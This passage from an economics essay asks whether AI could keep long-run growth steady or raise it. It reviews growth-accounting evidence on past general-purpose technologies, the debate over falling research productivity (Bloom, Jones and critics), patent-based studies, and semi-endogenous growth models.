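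Bakker and colleagues measured how much of US TFP growth in 1899–1941 came from Gordon's four groups of great inventions. They divided the private economy into 38 industries and weighted each industry's TFP growth by its share of output. The great inventions accounted for about 38 percent of the total, or 0.49 of 1.29 percentage points a year. Without wholesale and retail trade, which Gordon includes because cars made supermarkets possible, the share was 21 percent. The three industries that contributed most were retail and wholesale trade, railways and farming.

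Bakker and colleagues conclude that the great inventions were important but not dominant. They put more weight on an educated workforce, strong competition and American companies' willingness to scrap old equipment. But it is hard to separate an invention from its uses. Farmers benefited from combustion engines and from fertiliser that took large amounts of electricity to make, yet the calculation counts farming as a separate source of growth. When Bakker and colleagues add an estimate of spillovers within manufacturing, the great inventions' share of growth rises to 50 percent in the 1920s and 56 percent in the 1930s, which a supporter of Gordon could reasonably call dominant.

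The dispute matters for the claim that growth would have collapsed without new general-purpose technologies. If much of the growth came from many small improvements across ordinary industries, losing any one technology would have done less damage. Crafts and Woltjer go further and reject the idea that long-run TFP growth came from a succession of dominant general-purpose technologies. Steam never dominated British productivity growth, and electricity did not dominate American growth even in the 1920s. The case for computing is stronger, since it accounted for 54 percent of US TFP growth between 1974 and 2012, but its share was that high mainly because the rest of the economy contributed so little.

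These findings are still consistent with a weaker version of the stagnation scenario, in which new ideas of all sizes, from microchips to better ways of running a shop, together offset the exhaustion of older ones. AI has a smaller role in this version because it would be one source of new ideas among many. This version is also harder to test because there is no single technology whose rise and decline can be compared with overall growth.

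### The productivity J-curve

All three technologies took decades to affect growth. The delay was about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity after the first commercial power stations, and 35 for computing, counting from the microchip to the boom of 1995. Part of the delay may be measurement error. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips below its true level and later rises above it.

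Syverson explains the mechanism in the Economic Innovation Group essay. When companies reorganise around a new technology, they create something of lasting value, just as they do when they put up an office building. National accountants count the building as output, but they usually miss the reorganisation, even though they count the hours that went into it.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and their company assigns 10 of them to redesign its processes for a year. Measured output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the redesign were counted as output worth the 10 units those workers would have made, total output would still be 100. The next year all 100 workers return to production, and the better processes let them make 115 units. Measured output grows 28 percent, from 90 to 115, while true output grows only 15 percent, from 100 to 115.

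A second error occurs once the new processes are in use. They are now a kind of capital that helps produce the 115 units, but the statistics do not include them among the company's inputs. Measured TFP therefore overstates the gain in efficiency, because it includes output that is a return on the earlier investment. For other technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that the period of understatement could last well over a decade and the cumulative error could exceed 10 percent.

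The J-curve predicts that measured productivity will lag and later catch up, but not that long-run growth will stay the same. When companies stop increasing their spending on reorganisation and the unmeasured capital stops growing, both measurement errors disappear from the growth rate. Measured growth then equals true growth, which could be 2 percent or 10 percent, depending on the technology.

The idea also makes early data hard to interpret. If companies adopt AI widely and productivity growth stays slow for ten years, they may be making large unmeasured investments, or AI may not be helping much. Direct evidence on how much companies are spending on reorganisation would help distinguish the two. A later acceleration would show that there had been a delay, but not whether the higher growth was permanent.

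Syverson writes that earlier general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, which is more than growth-accounting estimates suggest for steam and electricity. Computing fits his description in 1995–2004. Electricity fits only if it is credited with much of the broader productivity growth of its time, because Crafts and Woltjer estimate that its own contribution never exceeded 0.4 points.

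### Technologies that improve research

These histories are a reasonable guide to how long a general-purpose technology takes to spread and how much it adds when people use it to produce goods and services, but a much poorer guide to the effects of a technology that does research. Steam engines and electric motors did not do research, and the computers of the 1990s helped researchers without replacing them.

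Growth accounting would also be a poor way to detect such an effect. If a computer helps a chemist discover a better plastic, the productivity gains appear in the plastics industry and the industries that use the material. The estimate for computing includes the cost of the chemist's computer but not the value of the discovery, unless a separate study of spillovers finds it.

Rinehart borrows a classification from Martin Baily and colleagues, who sort technologies by their effects into light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes. Light bulbs stand for inventions with a simple level effect, and dynamos for general-purpose technologies. Microscopes stand for inventions that make research itself more productive, and so might raise the long-run growth rate. Baily and colleagues think generative AI resembles both a dynamo and a microscope.

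Crafts came to a similar view of AI after two decades of work on earlier technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the first Industrial Revolution had lasting importance because it introduced a new "method of invention", which sped up long-run technological progress. Kishtainy describes this method as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. Crafts suggests that AI could be the basis of another industrial revolution if it makes research and development more productive.

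The British precedent supports the possibility of a lasting increase in growth, but not a sudden one. In Crafts and Woltjer's figures, TFP growth rose from 0.29 percent a year in 1760–1800 to 0.37 percent in 1800–1830 and 0.71 percent in 1830–1860. The increase took two generations, and growth was still slow by modern standards. People did all the inventing, so the pace depended on how quickly they could learn and apply the new methods. AI that did research by itself would not face the same limit, though it might face others.

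## Measurements of research effort and results within single fields

Economists have looked for the rise and decline seen in steam, electricity and computing in many other industries. Simon Kuznets, in *Secular Movements in Production and Prices* (1930), followed the output of individual industries over many decades in the United States and several European countries. Young industries typically grew fast and then slowed in percentage terms, while newer industries took the lead. Arthur Burns, in *Production Trends in the United States since 1870* (1934), examined about a hundred American production series. Growth slowed in most of them, but growth in total production did not.

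A total can grow steadily while growth in each of its parts slows, provided that new parts keep being added. Suppose mature industries make up three-quarters of an economy and grow 1 percent a year, while young industries make up the rest and grow 5 percent. Total output then grows 2 percent. Once the young industries mature and slow to 1 percent, total growth stays at 2 percent only if another group of young industries has grown to a quarter of the economy.

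The stagnation scenario depends on this pattern, but Kuznets and Burns measured output, and an industry's output can slow for reasons that have little to do with technology. For example, everyone who wants a bicycle may already own one. They also had no figures for how much research each industry did, so they could not tell whether improvements had become harder to find or inventors had moved on to newer industries.

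### Counting researchers as well as results

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared results with effort in computer chips, farming, medicine and individual companies, and then in the US economy as a whole. In most cases they calculated

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when scientists earn $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when they earn $80,000. Its effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years. The actual headcount is lower, because some of the money pays for equipment and materials.

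Bloom and colleagues used this measure to test the assumption in endogenous growth models that research productivity is constant. If it holds, a field that multiplies its research effort by ten should improve ten times as fast.

### The Moore's law calculation

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. With continuous compounding, the number grows about 35 percent a year (ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35), and this rate hardly changed between 1971 and 2014.

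To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of more than 35 companies. They counted everything that specialists such as Intel spent. For conglomerates such as IBM, they counted a share of spending equal to the share of the company's patents that were in semiconductors. After they divided by wages, effort had risen by a factor of 18. With effort in 1971 set to 1, the calculation is:

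- 1971: 35 ÷ 1 = 35 percentage points of growth per unit of effort
- 2014: 35 ÷ 18 = 1.9 percentage points of growth per unit of effort

Research productivity fell by about 94 percent. Spread over 43 years, that is 6.8 percent a year, or a halving every ten years.

Clancy cites an essay by Kressel, who agrees that each doubling of transistor counts has become harder but points out that engineers also work on other goals, such as energy efficiency. The TFP of the semiconductor industry should, in principle, capture improvements of every kind. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that research productivity by this measure still fell by more than 4 percent a year between 1975 and 2011.

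### Crops, medicine and companies

Most of the other cases also show a decline, though its size depends heavily on what counts as research. For each crop in the table, the first figure counts only research on making the plants more productive, and the second adds research on protecting them from pests and disease. For each disease, the first figure measures research effort by scientific publications and the second by clinical trials.

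| Case | Period | Measure of results | Change in research productivity (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | −6.8 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | −9.9 or −6.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | −7.3 or −4.4 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | −6.1 or −3.3 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | −3.4 or +1.3 |
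| New drugs | 1970–2015 | Number of approvals | −3.5 |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | −0.6 or −5.7 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | −6.1 or −10.1 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | −3.7 or −7.2 |
| US listed companies | Three decades | Growth in sales | −11.1 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | TFP growth | −5.1 |

Average yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while seed companies and public agencies expanded their research. Cotton is the table's one exception, and only on the broader measure. Yields also depend on weather, fertiliser and farmers' choices, so they are an imperfect measure of what researchers achieved.

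Bloom and colleagues measured new drugs by counting the compounds that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for the first time. Research effort rose by a factor of 9, faster than approvals, so research productivity fell. It was down by a factor of 11 in 2007 and by a factor of 5 in 2014. Counting approvals gives equal weight to minor and major drugs, which is one reason Bloom and colleagues put more weight on deaths from specific diseases.

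Research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. In an earlier version of their paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) noted that research productivity for cancer rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. A young field may have a period when each discovery makes the next one easier. Averages over several decades hide such periods, which matter for a technology as new as modern AI.

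The company data cover a much wider range of products. Among 469 listed firms that Bloom and colleagues could follow for three decades, research effort rose almost fourfold on average, and sales growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 9. In a larger sample of firms observed for two decades, research productivity rose in 22 percent of firms and stayed roughly constant in only 3 percent.

The company data are weaker evidence than the chip data. A company can increase its sales by entering a new market without inventing anything. Firms also often join the stock market when they are growing unusually fast, so some of the decline may come from companies getting older. Bloom and colleagues left out decades in which a firm shrank, but when they included those decades and counted any growth below 1 percent as 1 percent, the decline was almost as steep, at 10.3 percent a year. Boeing and Hünermund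 (2020) repeated the analysis with three decades of company data from China and Germany and found declines too.

### Whether new fields make up for old ones

Research could get harder within every field without getting harder overall, if new fields open up fast enough. In the simplest form of the stagnation scenario, they do open up fast enough. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a long critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, quotes an interview in which Nicholas Bloom raised the same question: "are there enough new fields that are coming into being to offset that?"

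Bloom and colleagues tested an extreme form of the idea, in which nobody can improve an existing technology and all growth comes from inventing new ones, such as steam power, then electricity, then the semiconductor. If new technologies were no harder to invent than before, a constant number of researchers could keep the whole economy growing at a steady rate. Total factor productivity (TFP) would measure their results, since it includes gains from both new and old technologies.

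"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by US investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose by a factor of 23 while TFP growth fell by almost half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Other measures of effort, including counts of researchers across OECD countries, give similar or larger declines in research productivity.

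Steam, electricity and semiconductors may each have opened a new supply of ideas, but the economy also needed far more researchers to find them. At the measured rate of decline in research productivity, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep TFP growth constant. It actually doubled about every 16 years, so growth slowed.

In the stagnation scenario, if research effort kept growing as fast as it did in the twentieth century, AI would need to contribute about as much as earlier technologies did. But growth in the number of US researchers has slowed, so AI would also have to make up for that, either through what people do with it or by doing some of the research itself.

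As computing spread in the 1990s, TFP growth rose by more than research effort did, and research productivity increased slightly. By the 2000s, research productivity was lower than in the 1980s by a factor of 1.7. Computing seems to have interrupted the decline for about a decade, much as it did for labour productivity growth.

The calculation does not show how fast the economy would have grown if research effort had stayed at its 1930s level. Dividing today's growth by 23 would not give the answer, because fewer researchers would have used up fewer of the easier ideas and left more to find. The calculation also does not show how much steeper the decline would have been without the semiconductor, since the figures already include every new technology that arrived.

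Chips show why the speed at which research productivity falls is a poor guide to how quickly a field runs out of ideas. Research productivity in chips fell about 13 percent over each two-year doubling. In the whole economy, TFP takes about 46 years to double at its average growth of 1.5 percent a year, and research productivity falls about 90 percent in that time. Of these fields, chips had the smallest fall in research productivity relative to the progress made. Long-run growth in semi-endogenous growth models depends on this ratio of decline to progress.

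Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that all the additional researchers might have gone into improving existing products, while the number inventing new kinds of product stayed the same. In that case, inventing new kinds of product would be no harder than before. They think this is unlikely because they know of no reason why a growing population would keep the number of such inventors constant if their work were still as productive as ever. But they had no data that separated the two groups, so it remains possible.

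### Disputes over what counts as an idea

Nobody knows how to count ideas, so Bloom and colleagues define a steady flow of ideas as one that produces steady percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues object that the conclusion depends on this definition. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because the yearly increase in transistors was more than a million times as large in 2014 as in 1971.

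Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues define ideas differently from case to case. For diseases, Bloom and colleagues measure years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has tended to rise by constant amounts. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing a definition to fit the historical trend guarantees that the flow of ideas looks steady, so research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. Using the same medical data, they find that research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to life expectancy, but rose by a factor of 1.2 if gains become harder as people live longer.

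Because of this inconsistency, the evidence does not fully support the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find." The inconsistency matters much less for the stagnation scenario, which is about whether income can keep growing by a constant percentage. Bloom and colleagues wrote that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The answer does not depend on how many separate ideas went into each improvement.

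Clancy uses corn to show how people can agree on the data and disagree about the conclusion. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research was roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. One person can say that the same effort produced the same improvement, while another can point out that growth slowed from 1.5 to 1 percent a year as yields rose from about 100 bushels per acre towards 150. Clancy finds "considerable consensus" that constant percentage growth has required more and more research in all but a few areas.

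Guzey and colleagues also point out that US TFP since 1950 has risen by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, as in Philippon's model. Even so, the amount added per researcher has fallen.

Researchers have also tried to measure scientific discoveries more directly. Clancy reports that each scientist publishes about as many papers as in most of the twentieth century, or slightly more. But the share of science Nobel prizes that went to work less than 20 years old fell from almost 90 percent before the 1970s to about 50 percent. Milojević counted the distinct phrases in the titles of equal-sized samples of papers from each year. The number rose over the twentieth century and has fallen since 2005. These indicators are all rough, and the Nobel trend, for example, may only reflect prize committees working through a backlog of older discoveries.

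### TFP and the Moore's law figure

Guzey and colleagues' more serious objection to the economy-wide result is that TFP measures innovation poorly. US TFP fell about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In France and the United Kingdom, TFP was lower in 2019 than in 2003, though it is implausible that either country had lost technology. TFP also falls in recessions and misses most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia.

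If TFP badly understates the contribution of new fields, the economy-wide test fails, and research may be as productive as ever. But for research productivity to have stayed constant since the 1930s, technology would now have to be improving about 41 times as fast as TFP growth indicates, or 41 percent a year if measured growth is 1 percent. Free online services and badly timed recessions cannot plausibly account for a gap that large.

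The objection also matters less for a forecast of measured income, because the 2 percent trend leaves out most of the benefit of free products too.

Guzey and colleagues also question the figure of 18 for chips. They reduce it in four steps:

1. Counting only the semiconductor share of every company's research lowers it to 8.
2. Assuming that half of semiconductor research now has other purposes, such as solar cells and sensors, lowers it to 4.
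3. Assuming that the average researcher has become a quarter as productive, because the most talented people moved to software, lowers it to 1.
4. Assuming that ageing companies have become half as good at turning ideas into products lowers it to 0.5.

On these numbers, chip research would have become easier. But only the first step uses data, which come from an alternative measure that Bloom and colleagues published themselves, and an eightfold increase still means that research productivity fell by 4.8 percent a year. Guzey and colleagues make clear that the other three steps are hypothetical, and they think it very unlikely that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. Their exercise is a good reason to distrust the precise number, but it does little to make a constant number plausible.

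### Less able researchers

The third of these steps raises the broader possibility that average talent falls as research expands. When few people work in research, they may be those with the most talent for it, and a larger workforce has to include people with less. Suppose the 100 most suitable people would each make one discovery a year, and the next 100 would each make one every two years. If research expands from the first group to both, discoveries per researcher fall from 1 to 0.75 a year, although no discovery has become harder to make.

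The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu developed this argument in 2024. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as a temporary decline in research productivity that occurs while a rising share of workers choose research over production. Once that share levels off, researchers' average ability stops falling, which ends whatever part of the productivity decline it caused.

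This would weaken the stagnation scenario, because it removes part of the slowdown that the scenario assumes AI will offset. Without AI, growth would slow less than a permanent shortage of ideas implies, so an AI contribution as large as that of earlier technologies could raise growth above 2 percent. Past increases in the number of researchers would also have added less real effort than they seemed to.

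Research spending already reflects some differences in ability, since companies usually pay less talented researchers less. Bloom and colleagues divide this spending by the average wage of college graduates to estimate research effort. If college expansion has lowered graduates' average ability, that wage has risen more slowly than pay for a given level of ability, and the calculation overstates the growth in research effort. They therefore repeated it with wages growing 1 percentage point faster each year. Research productivity still fell 5.8 percent a year in chips, 2.7 percent in US agriculture as a whole and 4.1 percent in the economy overall.

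For chips, the adjustment reduces the increase in effort from 18-fold to about 12-fold. Falling ability could explain the whole decline only if the average ability of chip researchers had fallen by almost 7 percent a year for four decades, beyond any fall reflected in their pay. It plausibly explains part of the decline, but probably not most of it.

### Patents per research dollar

Fort and colleagues separate the step from research to ideas from the step from ideas to growth, which Bloom and colleagues combine. They use patents to measure ideas, and their data cover almost all private US employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Research spending by these firms roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, as in the earlier work. They then look for four signs that ideas have become harder to find.

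Fort and colleagues first measured the number of patents per dollar of research and found that it had increased. The magazine Asterisk, describing an earlier version of the study, put the increase at about 50 percent since 1977, though with enough uncertainty that the true change might be zero. The number of breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, tripled per research dollar. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices, not wages. Adjusting for wages would have strengthened their finding, because skilled wages have risen faster than prices and the measured increase in research effort would have been smaller.

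They also estimated how many more patents a company obtains when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, a company that increased its research spending by 10 percent obtained about 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s the figure was 4.8 percent. They then tested whether companies in general were obtaining fewer patents for a given amount of research, and found a statistically significant long-term decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the test.

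Finally, they compared growth in each company's stock of patents with growth in its sales per worker. The relationship was positive in most periods and did not weaken. But the growth that patents and employment could not explain was lower after 2002. In their account, companies' own ideas continued to support growth while something else reduced it.

Differences in coverage explain part of the contrast with Bloom and colleagues. Among listed companies, patents per research dollar did fall, which matches older studies. But listed companies' share of US patents declined, and manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73 to 12 percent as software and service firms gained share. A study of established manufacturers can therefore miss the newer fields, which the stagnation scenario depends on.

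The two studies also measure different things, so the rise in patents per dollar that Fort and colleagues find is compatible with the decline that Bloom and colleagues measure. Suppose an economy has 100 ideas, and 10 researchers find 2 more a year. The stock of ideas grows 2 percent a year. Later the economy has 1,000 ideas, and each researcher finds 50 percent more a year than before. Growth of 2 percent now takes 20 new ideas a year, which requires 67 researchers, almost seven times as many, even though each one finds more ideas.

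Patents are also an incomplete record, since companies keep some inventions secret. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may have become scarcer. The steady relationship between patents and growth is some evidence that patents have not become less valuable, but it comes from comparing companies and does not establish that patents cause the growth.

Their results mainly change the explanation for the slowdown. If regulation or weaker competition is holding growth back, growth per researcher has still fallen, but the cause is not a shortage of ideas. Such causes could be reversed, and growth might then recover without AI. Fort and colleagues suggest another possibility, that companies now gain less from one another's ideas. If so, ideas now contribute less to growth overall, even though each company's own research works as well as it did.

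### Harder to find or harder to sell

Asterisk extends the market explanation, arguing that companies still invent as well as before but struggle to turn inventions into higher productivity across the economy. It points out that the average patent now raises its owner's stock price by less, even though breakthrough patents per research dollar have increased. A farmer who never hears about a better seed, or considers it too risky, gets no benefit from the research behind it. Yield statistics don't show whether a better seed was never invented or just never planted.

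Economy-wide productivity depends on how much each company sells as well as on how efficient it is. If two companies have the same number of workers, and one produces 100 units per worker and the other 50, the average is 75. If the more productive company grows to employ 80 percent of the workers, the average rises to 90 without any new invention. Asterisk cites research by Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity within US companies kept growing at about its earlier rate, but less productive companies gained market share. Akcigit and Ates attribute most of the wider loss of dynamism to companies no longer catching up with the leaders in their industries.

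Less efficient markets could well explain part of the recent slowdown, but they have trouble explaining the longer record. TFP growth fell by less than a factor of 2 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold. Less efficient markets may explain the fall in growth, but to explain the whole record, they would also have to have offset almost all of the acceleration that 23 times as much research should have brought, including during the postwar decades, when productivity was growing fast.

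Growth in U.S. manufacturing output per hour fell from about 3.5 percent a year in 1987–2007 to almost zero in 2010–2022, according to *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026). Lashkari and Pearce describe the slowdown as broad-based and do not attribute it to companies putting less effort into innovation. Growth per unit of research therefore fell sharply, which could be because useful ideas became scarcer or because companies got less out of them.

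If the main obstacle is in markets, AI could generate many more inventions while growth stayed near its old rate, because the inventions would face the same reluctant buyers and entrenched competitors. The outcome would resemble the stagnation scenario but have a different cause. In that case, AI that helped companies adopt existing ideas would raise growth more than AI that produced new ones.

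## Growth models in which a major technology leaves the growth rate unchanged

If a new technology makes every researcher twice as productive, growth rises at first, but economists' models differ on whether it stays higher. In the leading models from around 1990, it does. In semi-endogenous growth models, where ideas get harder to find, people end up richer than they would have been, but growth returns to its old rate. The scenario in which AI leaves long-run growth unchanged relies on the semi-endogenous result.

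### Two equations for new ideas

In Romer's model of 1990, the stock of ideas, *A*, is a count of designs for new products. Researchers add to it according to

new designs per year = *δ* × *H* × *A*

where *H* is the amount of skilled labour in research and *δ* is its productivity. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of *δ* × *H*.

*A* appears on the right side of the equation because researchers learn from earlier designs. An inventor can patent a new machine, but other inventors can still study the patent and use what they learn. An engineer today therefore achieves more than an equally educated engineer did 100 years ago. Romer assumes that each researcher's output of new designs is proportional to *A*, so a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth forever. A technology that doubled *δ* would permanently double the growth rate.

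Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth in the model was "more like an assumption than a result". If the help researchers got from earlier ideas grew more slowly than the stock of ideas, *A*, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing, but he considered whether they would diminish an empirical question that theory could not settle.

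Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model to fit the record of rising research effort and steady growth. With a separate term for research efficiency, *a*, the modified equation is

growth rate of *A* = *a* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth at any given moment if *λ* is 1, and raises it by less if *λ* is lower. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *β* = 3, each doubling of *A* makes the next percentage point of growth eight times as hard. With *β* = 0 and *λ* = 1, the equation is Romer's.

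The long-run growth rate follows in three steps:

1. If *a* is constant, the growth rate of *A* can stay constant only if *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*) stays constant.
2. If research effort grows at rate *n* and ideas grow at rate *g*, then *R*^*λ* grows at *λn* and *A*^*β* grows at *βg*.
3. These two effects cancel only if *λn* = *βg*, so *g* = *λn*/*β*.

The level of research efficiency, *a*, does not affect the long-run growth rate. A higher *a* makes each year's research more productive, but only a continuing increase in *a* could offset a continuing increase in the difficulty of research. The same is true of education. In a 2022 review, Jones considers researchers who all get 20 years of schooling, each year of which makes them 5 percent more productive. They achieve more than unskilled workers would, but only by a constant factor, which does not make growth permanent. An AI assistant that made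 every researcher three times as productive would have the same kind of effect.

If the share of people in research is constant, *n* equals population growth, so the model replaces Romer's assumption about ideas with one about people. Both models depend on something growing in proportion to its own size. Jones argues that this is natural for people because they reproduce, as cells and bacteria do, and that there is no comparable reason to expect it of ideas.

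### The effect of one doubling

Jones finds that the US data are roughly consistent with *β* = 3 if *λ* = 1. Suppose TFP is growing steadily at 1.3 percent a year, its average in his accounting for the period since 1950, and a new technology doubles *a* overnight. TFP growth doubles to 2.6 percent. But with faster progress, ideas also become harder to find at a faster rate, so growth starts to fall back.

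Growth returns to 1.3 percent once *A*³ is twice as high as it would have been without the new technology, because the extra difficulty then exactly offsets the extra efficiency. *A* is then higher by a factor of 2^(1/3), so the technology has permanently raised the level of TFP by about 26 percent without changing its long-run growth rate.

The table compares this path with Romer's model, in which growth would stay at 2.6 percent. The gains are relative to a path on which TFP keeps growing at 1.3 percent.

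| Years after the doubling | TFP growth if *β* = 3 (percent a year) | Gain in TFP if *β* = 3 | Gain in TFP in Romer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10 percent | 14 percent |
| 20 | 1.7 | 16 percent | 30 percent |
| 50 | 1.4 | 23 percent | 92 percent |
| 100 | 1.3 | 26 percent | 267 percent |

The two models differ enormously in the level of TFP after a century, but after ten years they differ by only 4 percentage points, which is too little to detect in noisy TFP statistics. Even a large, well-measured productivity boom in the first decade of AI would therefore not show which model is right.

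The size of a level effect depends on *β*. For corn and soybeans, where Jones reports values around 6 or 7, doubling research efficiency eventually raises the level of the technology by only 10 to 12 percent. For computer chips, where *β* is about 0.2, it eventually raises the level 32-fold. If the whole economy were like chips, the extra growth would fade so slowly that nobody alive at the time could tell it from a growth effect.

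An invention can be valuable without raising *a*. In the equation, an invention that arrives by luck and does not help later research raises only *A*. Growth then falls below its old rate, because further ideas are now harder to find, and *A* gradually returns to the path it would have followed anyway. A technology has a lasting effect only if it makes later discoveries easier. It can do this by giving researchers better tools or by opening a field where easy improvements remain, and general-purpose technologies plausibly do both.

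### Repeated doublings and the stagnation scenario

If research efficiency keeps growing, the same derivation gives

*g* = (growth of *a* + *λn*) / *β*

With *β* = 3 and *λ* = 1, holding TFP growth at 1.3 percent requires research effort and efficiency together to grow 3.9 percent a year. If effort grows 1 percent a year, efficiency has to grow 2.9 percent a year, doubling about every 24 years. In this stagnation scenario, a new technology makes research twice as productive roughly once a generation, and the long-run growth rate does not change. If the doublings stopped, growth would eventually fall to about 0.3 percent.

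If each doubling came all at once, growth would jump to 1.9 percent, fall to 0.95 percent over the next 24 years, and jump again. If the next technology did not arrive, growth would keep falling, to about 0.7 percent after another 24 years.

The required pace depends on how fast research effort grows. Several growth rates in this table come from Jones's figures for research employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in the United States.

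| Growth of research effort (percent a year) | Example | Required growth of efficiency (percent a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | OECD, 1981–2003 | None | – |
| 2.8 | OECD, 2003–2018 | 1.1 | 63 years |
| 2.1 | United States, 2003–2018 | 1.8 | 39 years |
| 1 | Slow population growth | 2.9 | 24 years |
| 0 | Constant population | 3.9 | 18 years |
| −1 | Shrinking population | 4.9 | 14 years |

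These figures are for TFP, but the scenario is about income per person. About 0.7 percentage points of the historical 2 percent growth came from more schooling and employment. Once those sources run out, TFP would have to grow 2 percent a year to keep income growth unchanged. With research effort growing 1 percent a year, efficiency would then have to double every 14 years instead of every 24.

Growth can stay in a familiar range even if new technologies do not keep exactly to this schedule. If effort grows 1 percent a year, TFP grows 0.8 percent a year when efficiency doubles every 48 years and 2.3 percent when it doubles every 12 years. AI could therefore be half or twice as important as the scenario requires, and growth would still be far from explosive.

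### An explanation that needs no new technologies

Research effort has historically grown much faster than 1 percent a year. It grew 4.1 percent a year in the OECD before 2003, and about 4.5 percent in the United States by Bloom and colleagues' longer measure. With *β* = 3 and constant research efficiency, effort growth of 4.1 percent produces TFP growth of about 1.4 percent, close to the actual rate. The model therefore explains the steady growth of the past without assuming that electricity or semiconductors made research more efficient.

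New technologies may still have made research more efficient. The estimate of *β* ≈ 3 comes from comparing TFP growth with research effort, assuming that research efficiency was constant. If new technologies were raising that efficiency all along, ideas must have been getting harder to find even faster than the estimate implies.

Suppose research effort grew 3.9 percent a year in the past and TFP grew 1.3 percent. Each row of the table fits these rates exactly.

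| *β* | Past growth of efficiency (percent a year) | Past TFP growth if efficiency had been constant (percent a year) | Future doubling time of efficiency needed to hold 1.3 percent, if effort grows 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.3 | 2.0 | 43 years |
| 3 | 0 | 1.3 | 24 years |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 17 years |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 13 years |

If *β* = 5, new technologies prevented growth from falling to 0.8 percent, much as in the stagnation scenario. If *β* = 3, they had no effect on growth, and if *β* = 2, something was making research less efficient. Aggregate data on research and growth cannot show which case is correct, because a higher *β* and faster growth in *a* have opposite effects on TFP. The data therefore do not establish that new technologies kept growth going.

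The table also shows that the scenario's account of the past makes its forecast harder to meet. If earlier technologies contributed a lot, *β* is high, and AI has to raise research efficiency faster to keep growth where it was. If they contributed nothing, AI can raise research efficiency more slowly, but there is no precedent for a technology doing so.

Computers, lasers and the internet automated parts of research, and Jones suggests in the 2022 review that "maybe absent this automation, growth rates would have slowed already". The brief rise in US research productivity during the computing boom of the 1990s fits this, but it is a single episode, and total factor productivity may have risen then for reasons that had little to do with research.

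Economists can estimate returns to scale separately by measuring how much income per person rises as population grows. In his growth accounting, Jones assumed a gain of one-third of a percent for every 1 percent more researchers, but he cites two studies of migration that point to larger effects. The study of European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 gives 0.7 to 1.3 percent, and the study of East Germans who settled in West Germany after the Second World War gives 0.89 percent.

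With a value of 0.89, research effort growing 3.9 percent a year should have produced TFP growth of about 3.5 percent. Actual growth was far lower, so research efficiency would have had to fall, contrary to the scenario's claim. But Jones suspects that the migration estimates are too high for a whole economy, since a region can gain workers and businesses at another region's expense. For now, the migration estimates are a weak reason to doubt the scenario's account of the past.

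In another group of models that explain the record, the number of product lines grows with the number of researchers, so each line has about as many researchers as before and keeps improving at the same rate. Ideas within a line do not get harder to find, and a technology that made research more efficient on every line would raise growth permanently, as in Romer's model. Jones sees the evidence of falling research productivity within individual fields as a problem for these models.

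### New ideas from combinations of old ones

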